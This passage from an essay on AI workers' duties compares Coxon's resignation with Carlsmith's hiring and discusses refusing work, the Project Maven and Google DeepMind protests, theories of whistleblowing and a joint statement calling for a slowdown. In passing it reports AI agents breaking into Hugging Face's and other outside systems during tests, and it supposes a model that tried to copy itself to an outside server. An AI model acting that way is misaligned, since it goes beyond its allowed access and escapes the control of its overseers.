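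If only differences matter, a person's duties depend on her leverage, meaning how much she can change in her position. A recruiter who persuades an irreplaceable researcher to join a company may have more leverage than a hundred engineers. An engineer may have a lot of leverage while she can delay a launch by reporting a failed test, but very little a week later.

The view runs into difficulty when several people each do enough to cause a disaster. Suppose two companies release dangerous models on the same day, and either model alone would have caused a catastrophe. If each company knew what the other was about to do, neither made a difference, and on the strict version of the view neither did wrong. Parfit avoids this conclusion by holding that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004),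 Eggleston objects that this makes mere participation matter morally, which he thinks is inconsistent with Parfit's reasons for rejecting shares. Katz argues that a purchase can causally contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway. Someone who agrees could say that both companies caused the catastrophe, but would have to give up the idea that only differences matter.

The view also treats contributors and outsiders alike. A journalist who has never contributed to AI may have more leverage than most of a company's staff if she can publish its hidden test results. A retired researcher who spent ten years making models more powerful may have none, and if so, the view implies that she owes no more than her neighbours do. Her past would matter only if it gave her something she could use now, such as inside knowledge or money. So anyone who accepts the view must either deny that people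 have remedial duties or explain those duties by their good effects, for example by saying that people take fewer risks with others' lives when they expect to have to make amends.

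## Resigning or staying

Resigning is the most drastic step a small contributor might have to take, and the four views disagree about who has to take it. The choices of two researchers illustrate the disagreement. Both think AI could cause human extinction and that no company yet knows how to build superhuman AI safely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, while Joe Carlsmith joined it in November 2025 and explained publicly why he thought he should.

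### Why Coxon left

Coxon, who is 27, announced his resignation on 8 September in a series of posts on X. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish news report, translates nearly all of them. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of irresponsibility. He argued that entering the last stage of a race to superhuman AI is an arrogant gamble, and that nobody should start it from a private company's internal chat. He wrote that anyone who tries to make such systems safe in a hurry should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better course.

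He thought there might be one. Warning signs such as the July attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into the company's systems during a test, had made it more practical for American companies to agree on a pace. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race. Doing so might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. So he left mainly because of where he thought the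 race was heading.

Coxon appealed to other researchers without telling them to quit. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes him asking whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He wrote that they could keep their heads down and tell themselves that it was happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. Researchers can make such demands without resigning, at least for a while.

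Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned, and staff must stay for six before any of their shares vest. Headlines saying that he gave up his equity were therefore slightly misleading, because he gave up shares that he would have started to receive two months later. Outsiders can't say how large the sacrifice was without knowing how many shares were involved. He truthfully told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but he still owns equity in OpenAI. If anything, that makes his warning more credible, since his OpenAI shares would probably lose value if governments acted on it.

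Colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who had put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers' methods only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to the technology blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

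paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. That goes a little too far, because whether rivals would slow down if Anthropic did is also a factual question. But Coxon and his colleagues agree about enough of the facts that their main dispute is over what to do about them.

### Why Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he led a team that studied the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic hired him to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the written guidelines for its behavior. He thought the work would matter more as models became more powerful, and that his background in philosophy suited him to it.

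He admitted that most of the risk may come from AI systems that ignore their guidelines, in which case better guidelines would not help much. Building a system that obeys a rule against taking over the world is much harder than writing the rule. He gave this objection some weight but still thought the work was worth trying.

He tentatively thought that Anthropic does more good than harm. A leading AI company, he thought, can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, publishing the results and using its authority to support regulation. He guessed that these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, and he felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he warned that this comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he was less sure of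 his answer than he would like. He also distrusted any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

He then argued that the answer doesn't settle whether he should work there. On average, a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But a particular employee's work can reduce that harm. He gave the example of people he knew who do safety research at Anthropic, including Hubinger, and said it seemed right to him that they work there even if the company is harmful overall. This judgment is the weakest step in his argument, because most people find it hard to believe that colleagues they like and admire are doing something wrong.

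Before he joined Anthropic, he spent some time agreeing with the company on what he could say in public. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he may write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected some pressure from colleagues, confidential information and the way readers treat anyone who works for an AI company. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if that pressure stopped him from writing what he wanted to.

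He also acknowledged that the job could distort his judgement, since people absorb the opinions of those around them and he would be spending his days with people who believe in the company. His main protection was that he had already published his views, so that he and others could see whether they drifted. He also planned to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic, and to avoid depending on its money. When a reader asked why he would accept equity at all, given that a decision in favour of safety might then cost him a lot, he agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly to donate money and partly for his own freedom and his family, and to give them up later if he changed his mind.

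Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought Anthropic might play an important part in that. He held that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify it. In his view, the only good argument for trying to build it now is that someone else will otherwise.

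Coxon rejected that argument, and he and Carlsmith disagree mainly about whether rivals would join a slowdown. Carlsmith supported a global agreement to hold back, but thought that some companies would continue at full speed whatever Anthropic did. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, says that such rivals would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, since they could then hire more easily. Carlsmith wrote before the events of 2026. By October, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all said that development needs to slow down, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, and a coordinated slowdown still faces several obstacles, but they somewhat weaken the claim that nobody else would ever cooperate.

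### Stopping is not the same as leaving

Someone who has a duty to stop contributing to a dangerous project does not always have a duty to leave the company that runs it. A pretraining researcher who moves to a team that studies how to detect deception in models has stopped, or nearly stopped, making models more powerful, but she still works for the same employer. A researcher can also leave a company and keep contributing, as Coxon did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic to do pretraining. He stopped contributing when he quit the industry in September.

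The difference between leaving the company and stopping the work matters most when leaving is expensive. The engineer in the earlier example would lose $900,000 by resigning and had to bear at most $500,000, so she was permitted to stay. But if she could transfer to a safety team on the same pay, stopping her current work would cost her almost nothing, and the cost of resigning would no longer excuse her for continuing it. Many AI staff who say they can't afford to leave may likewise be able to stop the work they're doing now without losing much money.

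A transfer to safety research also has drawbacks as a way to stop contributing to AI risk. The company can fill her old post, which leaves it with the same capacity to build models and an additional safety researcher. If she spends her time getting the next model ready for sale, she has hardly stopped contributing. Her managers may also move her back.

Kutz would probably say that a transfer is not enough unless the new job makes sense apart from the company's main project, because otherwise she is still taking part in it. Those who care only about the difference she makes would ask her to transfer, resign or stay in her current job, whichever reduces the danger most. If the duty is only to reduce her causal share, the transfer satisfies it to the extent that her new work adds less to the threat.

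### What the four views ask of the two men

Coxon's work clearly added to capabilities. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, suggests that building larger models and training them on more data probably speeds up progress more than anything else. His causal share was therefore probably larger than most of his colleagues', though a job title is only weak evidence of that. On a proportional view, he had to stop, and he owes more than most for the three years before he did. On Kutz's view, he had to withdraw and disavow the project regardless of his share, and his public resignation did both.

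Carlsmith's work is harder to classify. A model with a reliable character may be less dangerous, but it is also a better product. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This method counts as a safety technique, but it has arguably sped up the whole field. If Claude's character helps to sell Claude, and the revenue pays for the next model, Carlsmith has a small causal share in the threat. He would have that share even if he reduced the danger overall, because a share measures only what a person adds to the threat. So the proportional view gives him a slight reason not to take the job.

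The complicity view counts against him more heavily. Like Miriam, who said she only worked in the lab, he could not describe his work without mentioning what his employer is building. He also knows more about the danger than almost anyone, and on Lepora and Goodin's account knowledge makes an accomplice more responsible. He can reply that he doesn't share the aim of building superintelligence as soon as possible, and that he joined for a greater good.

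Whether Carlsmith can claim a greater good depends on who would have had his job instead. Suppose his work lowers the risk of extinction by two in a billion more than the work of the person Anthropic would otherwise have hired. With 8 billion people alive, he prevents 16 expected deaths. Suppose his presence also makes officials trust the company more than they should, which raises the risk by one in a billion and causes 8 expected deaths. He still does more good than harm, preventing 8 expected deaths on balance. But if he could have prevented 12 by working somewhere else, he should have gone there. Carlsmith said that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere.

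For Coxon, the same calculation may have favoured leaving even if he was easy to replace. If Anthropic could hire an equally good pretraining researcher within weeks, he had little influence over the danger while he stayed, so he gave up little by leaving. A public warning from someone who has just resigned may have more influence. If nobody had listened to him, though, it would be hard to explain on this view why he should have left.

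An employee's presence can also lend a company legitimacy. The complaint that the average effective altruist makes AI companies look safer than they are applies more strongly to Carlsmith, who was known for his work on AI risk before Anthropic hired him. He conceded that his choice would signal some approval, and wrote about his doubts at length so that people could see how much he approved. That helps those who read him, but many more people will learn only that someone prominent who worries about AI risk now works at Anthropic. Some who do read him may admire Anthropic for letting its staff say such things. On the complicity view, his statement matters even if it persuades nobody.

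The remaining question is how much either man had to give up. By leaving, Coxon gave up his salary and the shares that were about to start vesting. If future rewards from a wrongful project do not count as a loss, he lost only the difference between his salary and what he can earn outside the industry. A 27-year-old with his skills can probably earn a good living, so on most versions of the view that duties are limited by how much they make people give up, he had to stop contributing. He seems to have wanted no other role at an AI company, so stopping meant leaving.

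Carlsmith could presumably have kept his old job, so declining Anthropic's offer would have cost him only money he had never had. On the cost view, he therefore has no excuse for joining if joining was wrong. He mentioned personal reasons for wanting the equity, such as security and perhaps children. These might justify keeping the money if the job is permissible, but they could hardly make taking the job permissible. If Tadros is right that benefiting from a project increases what a person owes, Carlsmith's duties will grow as his shares vest.

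### Advice about taking these jobs

80,000 Hours says "it's complicated" whether people should work at a leading AI company. Its guide recommends certain jobs there, such as safety research, the design of company safety policies, and information security, which includes preventing model theft. Like Carlsmith, it thinks such work can reduce the danger even if the company as a whole increases it. But it says that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up progress towards dangerous systems, including jobs in sales, marketing, operations and human resources as well as engineering. It advises people to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them succeed, a condition that applies to recruiters as much as to pretraining researchers.

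In its guide, 80,000 Hours puts little weight on replaceability and says there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else will do it. That is close to the principle Glover criticised. But 80,000 Hours treats avoiding work that mainly speeds up AI as a good rule of thumb with exceptions, such as when an unusually responsible company might prevent more reckless ones from taking the lead.

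Those who accept a job should stay ready to quit, which means keeping enough savings and enough friends outside the company. They should also notice if their work changes. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied to work on safety, so someone could join for Carlsmith's reasons and end up doing Coxon's job.

The guide was last substantially updated in August 2024, long before the events that led Coxon to leave, and its assessments of particular companies are out of date. The same organisation has since put more emphasis on the alternatives. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd said in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that people can move into AI policy, communications or operations within a few months, often without a technical background. He also urged them to build political support for a pause, because companies are unlikely to pause voluntarily.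 If he is right, the good Carlsmith could do at Anthropic has to be weighed against more and better options elsewhere.

The organisation discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded, and that his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The people who fund, give and follow the advice are often close to one another. That doesn't show the advice is wrong, but it should worry anyone who takes seriously Carlsmith's warning about absorbing other people's opinions.

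Some critics think the advice is much too permissive. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects that the 80,000 Hours job board makes AI companies look more careful than they have been, by presenting their vacancies as "handpicked" ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Others argue that most safety research inside these companies serves the next product, since a method that makes a model easier to control also makes it easier to sell. They also think one more safety researcher cannot change the balance, because the companies spend far more on making models powerful than on making them safe. And they doubt that employees can steer a company from within, because the most reckless competitor sets the pace for everyone.

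They also reject the idea that young researchers should join to gain experience. AI companies are so selective that anyone they would hire can already do good research elsewhere. This seems a strong argument against taking a capabilities job to advance one's later career. It is weaker when applied to someone like Carlsmith, whose work depends on access to a model that outsiders cannot change.

### What earlier resignations achieved

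If resigning is a duty only when it does some good, the effects of past resignations matter. *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador, counts Coxon's as the twelfth departure of its kind since the founding of Anthropic. Anthropic was itself founded by a group of staff who left OpenAI in 2021. One of them, Benjamin Mann, later said they felt that safety wasn't the priority there. They gained enormous influence by leaving, but they also added another company to the race. Whether their exit was a success depends on the answer to Carlsmith's question about whether Anthropic does more good than harm.

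The resignations of 2024 had more modest results. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that April because he had lost confidence that its leaders would act responsibly, and he refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. Until May, OpenAI had used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign such agreements. According to 80,000 Hours, it gave up the practice because of a public outcry. This is good evidence that publicity can change a company's conduct, but the change concerned what former staff may say and did nothing directly to slow research.

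Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and he said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Several of the team's senior members left that spring, reportedly because OpenAI had not given them the computing power it had promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Perhaps the team's work would have continued if they had stayed, or perhaps they left because OpenAI had already effectively abandoned it. The case shows that when safety staff leave, a company may simply do less safety work.

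More recently, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. He wrote that the world was in danger and that he and his colleagues constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, though he gave no specific examples. That same month, Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. The timing doesn't show that Sharma's resignation made Anthropic less careful, and we should be just as cautious about assuming that Coxon's resignation caused what followed it.

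Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay that called for a slower pace of AI development, and other executives agreed with him. He might have published the same essay if Coxon had stayed. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow the work down, and by September both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training because their models had broken into outside systems. Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon, so he knew of the warning, but his comment doesn't show that it changed his plans.

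According to paddo, Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. Politicians cited him too, but mostly to support what they already wanted. ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by recalling his plan for a law to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and that Representative Lori Trahan promoted an AI oversight bill she had already introduced with a Republican colleague.

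Former staff also get to speak to lawmakers. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI in February 2024, testified with other former insiders at a Senate hearing that September (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal told them that they had seen at first hand how the companies dealt with safety. In October 2026 Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*). Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined remotely. Coxon told the council that a switch for shutting down rogue AI systems would not be enough in the long run, and that development of the most advanced models has to slow down.

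At the same hearing, a representative of OpenAI said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe was unacceptable, and that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep control of it. KSAT reports that she said this when Menin asked the companies to quantify the danger. Lawmakers can hold the company to statements like this. But Menin already wanted to pass a package of AI bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear only after her office warned that it could subpoena them. Coxon may therefore have helped Menin's case without being necessary to it.

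The most powerful threat to resign came from a group. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, allegedly for dishonesty. The staff threatened to leave, Microsoft seemed ready to hire them, and Altman returned as chief executive while most of the board lost their seats. The evidence that the threat brought him back goes beyond the order of events, because the employees said exactly what they wanted and the company could not have carried on without them. Since they used their power to restore a chief executive, the case hardly shows that exits make AI safer. But it does suggest that if a large part of a company's research staff threatened to leave over safety, the company might give in, even though it could easily do without any one of them.

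### What evidence would settle it

The public record mostly covers people who publicized their resignations, and what happened afterward. To measure how a resignation affects a company's work, we would need to know how long the post stayed empty, how good the replacement was, and whether the next model was late. We could also compare teams that lost a researcher with similar teams that did not. If the teams recovered within weeks, anyone who wants to justify resigning by its effects would have to rely on publicity, encouraging others to leave, or what the researcher does next.

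Evidence about publicity would mostly have to come from inside the companies. An August draft of Amodei's essay would suggest that Coxon had little to do with it, while messages showing that executives decided to write it because of his posts would suggest that he prompted it. Researchers could also ask staff whether his resignation made them more likely to leave or to refuse some of their work. It would be better to survey staff both a few weeks before a public resignation and after it, since people are poor judges of what changed their minds.

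The case for staying needs testing just as much. Anthropic could publish a list of the times safety staff asked for a delay that would cost the company money, with its decision each time. If it nearly always refused, Carlsmith's hopes for influence would look naive, though he might still do good through his work on Claude. Researchers could more easily study whether his presence misleads people. They could tell one group that well-known critics of AI work at a company, tell another group nothing about its staff, and compare how much each group trusts the company to regulate itself.

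Such evidence could settle the question for someone who cares only about the difference a job makes, and would help anyone who thinks a greater good can justify complicity. But it would not show whether Coxon was complicit, in Kutz's sense, while he stayed.

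## Refusing particular work and raising concerns

A researcher who stays at an AI company can still refuse some of the work her managers give her. When Coxon appealed to other researchers, he had in mind one such task, launching a reinforcement learning run on a system that nobody rigorously understands. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards for success. A researcher who shares his fears could tell her manager that she won't help launch such a run, and carry on with the rest of her job.

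Refusing particular work, like transferring to a safety team, usually costs an employee much less than resigning. She might lose a bonus or a promotion, but she keeps her salary and her unvested shares unless the company dismisses her.

### Project Maven

The best-known refusal in the industry was over Google's contract for Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google began the work in 2017. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. They made up just under 5% of the roughly 85,000 staff at Google's parent company. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Later that year it dropped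 its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

Few of the 4,000 worked on Maven, so most of them had no work of their own to refuse. Nine engineers in the cloud division did, and they declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military work. Bloomberg reported that managers postponed the feature. The engineers were influential inside the company, which probably made it harder to give the job to someone else.

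The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work, and in 2024 it won a $480 million contract for a later version. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work.

But the refusal still had some effect eight years later. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes a March 2026 newspaper report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because it had given up a contract in 2018 when its staff protested. Their reluctance did not stop the 2026 deal, though it may have delayed it.

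### When refusing only moves the task

Maven's opponents at Google could refuse to work on it because it was separate from the rest of the company's business. A training run for a general-purpose model is harder to separate from a company's other work. An engineer who declines to launch the run may already have spent six months preparing its data, and if so, she has refused only a small part of her contribution. Refusing a task fulfills a duty to stop contributing only if that task accounts for most of what a person adds to the danger.

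Someone else may also do the work if one person refuses. Suppose twenty engineers know how to launch the run, and the manager asks them one by one until somebody agrees. If each is 50% likely to refuse, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty refuse is about one in a million. Even if each is 90% likely to refuse, the chance is about 12%. A manager who needs only one volunteer will usually find one, though a respected engineer's refusal might persuade others and make it more likely that everyone refuses.

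If an engineer refuses a task and a colleague does it instead, whether the substitution matters depends on why she had a duty to refuse. If she had to reduce her own causal share, she has done so, though her colleague now has the share she gave up. If she had to reduce the risk, she has achieved almost nothing. On Kutz's view, she has withdrawn from the work only if it was a separate project, as Maven was. An engineer who declines to launch a run but stays on the team building the model is still taking part.

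A refusal can do more if the company needs that particular person's agreement. Suppose a company's rules say that an evaluator must sign a safety report before any release, and she won't sign because the model failed a test. Her managers must then either fix the fault or overrule her, which leaves a record. An engineer who swaps shifts to avoid launching a run leaves no such record, and her managers may not know she objected.

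A contributor who refuses work should say why and what would change her mind. If she would help once an outside team had tested the model, for example, her managers could arrange the test. She also owes her replacement an explanation. He may be a junior colleague who needs the job to stay in the country, and it would be unfair to leave him with work she thinks is wrong without telling him so.

Refusals may also become less effective as companies give more of the work to AI, because managers don't need to find a willing colleague if a model can do what an engineer declines to do. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, according to research Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude already wrote most of the code the company added to its software.

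### Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Alex Turner did safety research at Google DeepMind for more than two years and left in June 2026. Nobody had asked him to do military work, so he had no task to refuse. He tried to stop the company from making the deal.

By his account, he began by objecting to Google's sales of cloud services to US immigration agencies. He widened his campaign in February, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, which he thought would allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wrote to senior executives, who did not reply. When he posted about the issue in an internal channel, more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he wrote to them privately about a petition. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed it. It was addressed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to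 support lethal autonomous weapons.

Turner also used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms that the company could offer the Pentagon. It included a review body whose advice the leadership could reject only if it disclosed the rejection in a yearly report to AI staff. Turner reasoned that if Dean told Pichai only not to sign a bad deal, the result would be a bad deal that looked better. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner never received their evaluation. In late April he and more than 600 other employees asked Pichai to reject classified contracts, but Google signed anyway.

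This account comes only from Turner, who lost the dispute. *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, a Romanian news report from Antena 3, says a Google spokesperson described the company as receptive to his ideas. Google also said that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, though Turner says the contract's wording on this is not binding. He guesses that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, but nobody can check this. Dean left in August, and Turner knows of no public evidence that the deal was the reason. Turner also reports that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so objections inside the company sometimes work.

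Still, his experience weakens the case for staying to have influence. Hundreds of colleagues supported him, outside experts had praised his detailed proposal, and the chief executive wanted it evaluated, yet he could not find one binding concession in the contract. About 600 of Google's nearly 195,000 employees (0.3%) signed the April letter, compared with almost 5% in 2018. Perhaps a larger protest would have worked again.

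Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at the same company, had worked on AI for electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Like Turner, she objected to what her employer was selling but had no work on the deal that she could refuse. When a company sells one general-purpose model to everyone, the people who improve it contribute to every use, and they can't easily avoid contributing to the uses they object to without quitting.

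Turner thinks colleagues who signed the 2018 pledge had a further reason to act. He says they could honestly explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it, or quit. Such a duty comes from a promise and does not depend on anyone's share of the threat. A recruiter who has publicly promised to leave if her company drops a safety rule must keep her word, just as a chief scientist must.

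### Two theories of the duty to speak

Turner told the public what had happened only after he decided to leave, but others have criticised their employer without leaving. Hubinger and Marks did so at Anthropic, and Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he was "incredibly ashamed" of the Pentagon deal, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Were they obliged to speak, or only permitted to?

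Richard De George, a philosopher who wrote a standard textbook on business ethics, gives an answer based on preventing harm. On his account, an employee may take her concern outside the company if three conditions hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. She has reported the danger to her immediate superior.
3. Her superior has done nothing effective, and she has tried the other internal procedures, up to the board if necessary.

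She must take it outside if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis bases the duty to blow the whistle on the employee's own part in the wrong. He argues that a person must reveal what she has learned through her work if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily and believes that it is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to that wrong if she keeps quiet. Both beliefs must be justified and true. He does not require that speaking up will prevent any harm.

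Davis thinks that De George's account misdescribes typical whistleblowers. We usually excuse people from preventing harm when doing so would require a great sacrifice, yet whistleblowers often lose their careers. They also often fail to prevent any harm. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, argued against its launch in January 1986. Seven astronauts died, and he later told a presidential commission what had happened. His testimony could not save them, but on Davis's view he should still have testified, because his silence would have helped his company give a misleading account of the disaster.

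The theories disagree about who at an AI company must speak. Suppose a contractor who repairs laptops finds a report the company has hidden, showing that its new model tried to copy itself to an outside server. De George writes about employees, but if the point is to prevent harm, the contractor has nearly as strong a reason to speak as anyone else who has seen the report, because his duty follows from what he knows and can prove. On Davis's theory he has little or no duty, because repairing laptops barely contributes to the wrong.

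Suppose a pretraining researcher has no hidden documents and knows only that her team is training a model more powerful than it can reliably control. De George would not require her to go public, since she can't prove much and has little reason to expect results. Davis would require it if the project is wrong and she justifiably believes it is, because in his view her duty follows from her contribution to the project.

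It is less clear that her duty grows with her contribution. Suppose two engineers both know about the hidden report, and one did a hundred times as much as the other to build the model. On Davis's theory, both must reveal all of it. The lesser contributor's smaller part might affect how much she must risk, or which of them should go first, but the public needs the same information in either case.

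Davis's theory would be hard to accept as a complete account, because the contractor surely ought to do something about a report that could save lives. But one can accept both theories. Anyone with good evidence of a serious danger has some duty to pass that evidence on, and someone who helped create the danger has a further reason to do so, which may require her to take greater risks.

### What counts as information

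Some critics doubted that Coxon had blown the whistle. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that he offered no documents or examples that regulators could act on. She quoted Ian Krietzberg, a reporter at Puck News, as saying that Coxon had revealed nothing about either company's practices that wasn't already public. The journalist Taylor Lorenz thought such a vague warning would spread fear and lead to terrible policy.

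By De George's standard they have a point. Without evidence that would convince an impartial observer, Coxon may have been free to speak but was not obliged to. But he did tell the public what people inside the companies believe, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed it within a day. A company's estimate of its own chance of killing everyone matters to the people it puts at risk, even if it isn't a secret document.

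Forlini also saw an advantage in his vagueness, because uneasy researchers may find it easier to speak if they don't have to prove a particular offence. Many small contributors are uneasy but have no such proof. A recruiter, for example, may know only that several candidates turned down jobs because the technology frightened them. She could truthfully say so without claiming to know whether they were right.

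### Inside first, then outside

De George expects an employee to begin with her manager, and there are good reasons to. She may have misunderstood a test, and the manager may be able to fix the problem quickly. An internal report also avoids giving dangerous information to outsiders. If she has found a way to steal a model, publishing it would help thieves before the company could stop them. A regulator comes next, before the public, because it can demand documents and keep them confidential.

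Sometimes she may skip a step, most obviously when she lacks time. If the company plans to release a model in ten days and the internal process takes a month, she can't wait for it. Turner didn't know how soon Google might sign, so he approached prominent researchers outside the company while he was still lobbying inside it. But he refused to talk to reporters, even off the record, while his internal campaign continued.

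She may also skip a report that would tell nobody anything new. An engineer who finds a failed test should tell her manager, who may not know about it. But if she worries that the whole project could end in catastrophe, she would be repeating what her chief executive has said in public, so the internal step takes a single conversation. Her opinion is not confidential in the way a method of stealing a model is, so she has less reason to start with a regulator.

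A third reason is that the people who receive the report are likely to punish her or destroy the evidence. The EU's whistleblower directive lets a person report to the authorities without reporting internally first. It also protects her if she goes public because the authorities failed to act in time, usually within three months. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that the authorities would probably not deal with her report or would expose her to retaliation.

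The exception does not always allow an AI researcher to go straight to the press, even though the damage people fear from AI is irreversible. The danger must also be imminent or manifest, and a researcher who expects a catastrophe within ten years usually has time to report a particular fault to someone who can fix it.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees can also raise concerns together. On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand staff of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that competitive pressure discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the public list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*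 (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The total later reached 1,386.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic welcomed the agreement across the field. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply.

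The statement's effect is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer, but the break-ins by their own models were reason enough to do so. Nolan reported in September that OpenAI had begun training a new model on 28 August, which it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

Signing did not commit anyone to refuse work or leave. It also took less courage than an ordinary protest because chief executives signed too, though almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names. Some may have valued their privacy, but others probably thought that signing even this mild request could hurt them. Signing is therefore a reasonable start for a small contributor, but in most cases it will not fulfill a duty to raise concerns about her own work.

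The statement may have been more useful to the signatories. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed it to help establish common knowledge. Once it appeared, an engineer who might only have suspected that many colleagues were worried knew that they were, and her colleagues knew that she knew.

Whether common knowledge helps depends on what each company wants. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if none did. In that case, a company that learns its rivals are willing to slow down has even more to gain by speeding up, and only an enforceable agreement will stop it. But if each company would prefer to slow down as long as enough others did, finding out what the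 others think could solve much of the problem. Engineers who fear being the only one to refuse are often in this second situation, which is easier to resolve.

### Must people who can do little alone organise?

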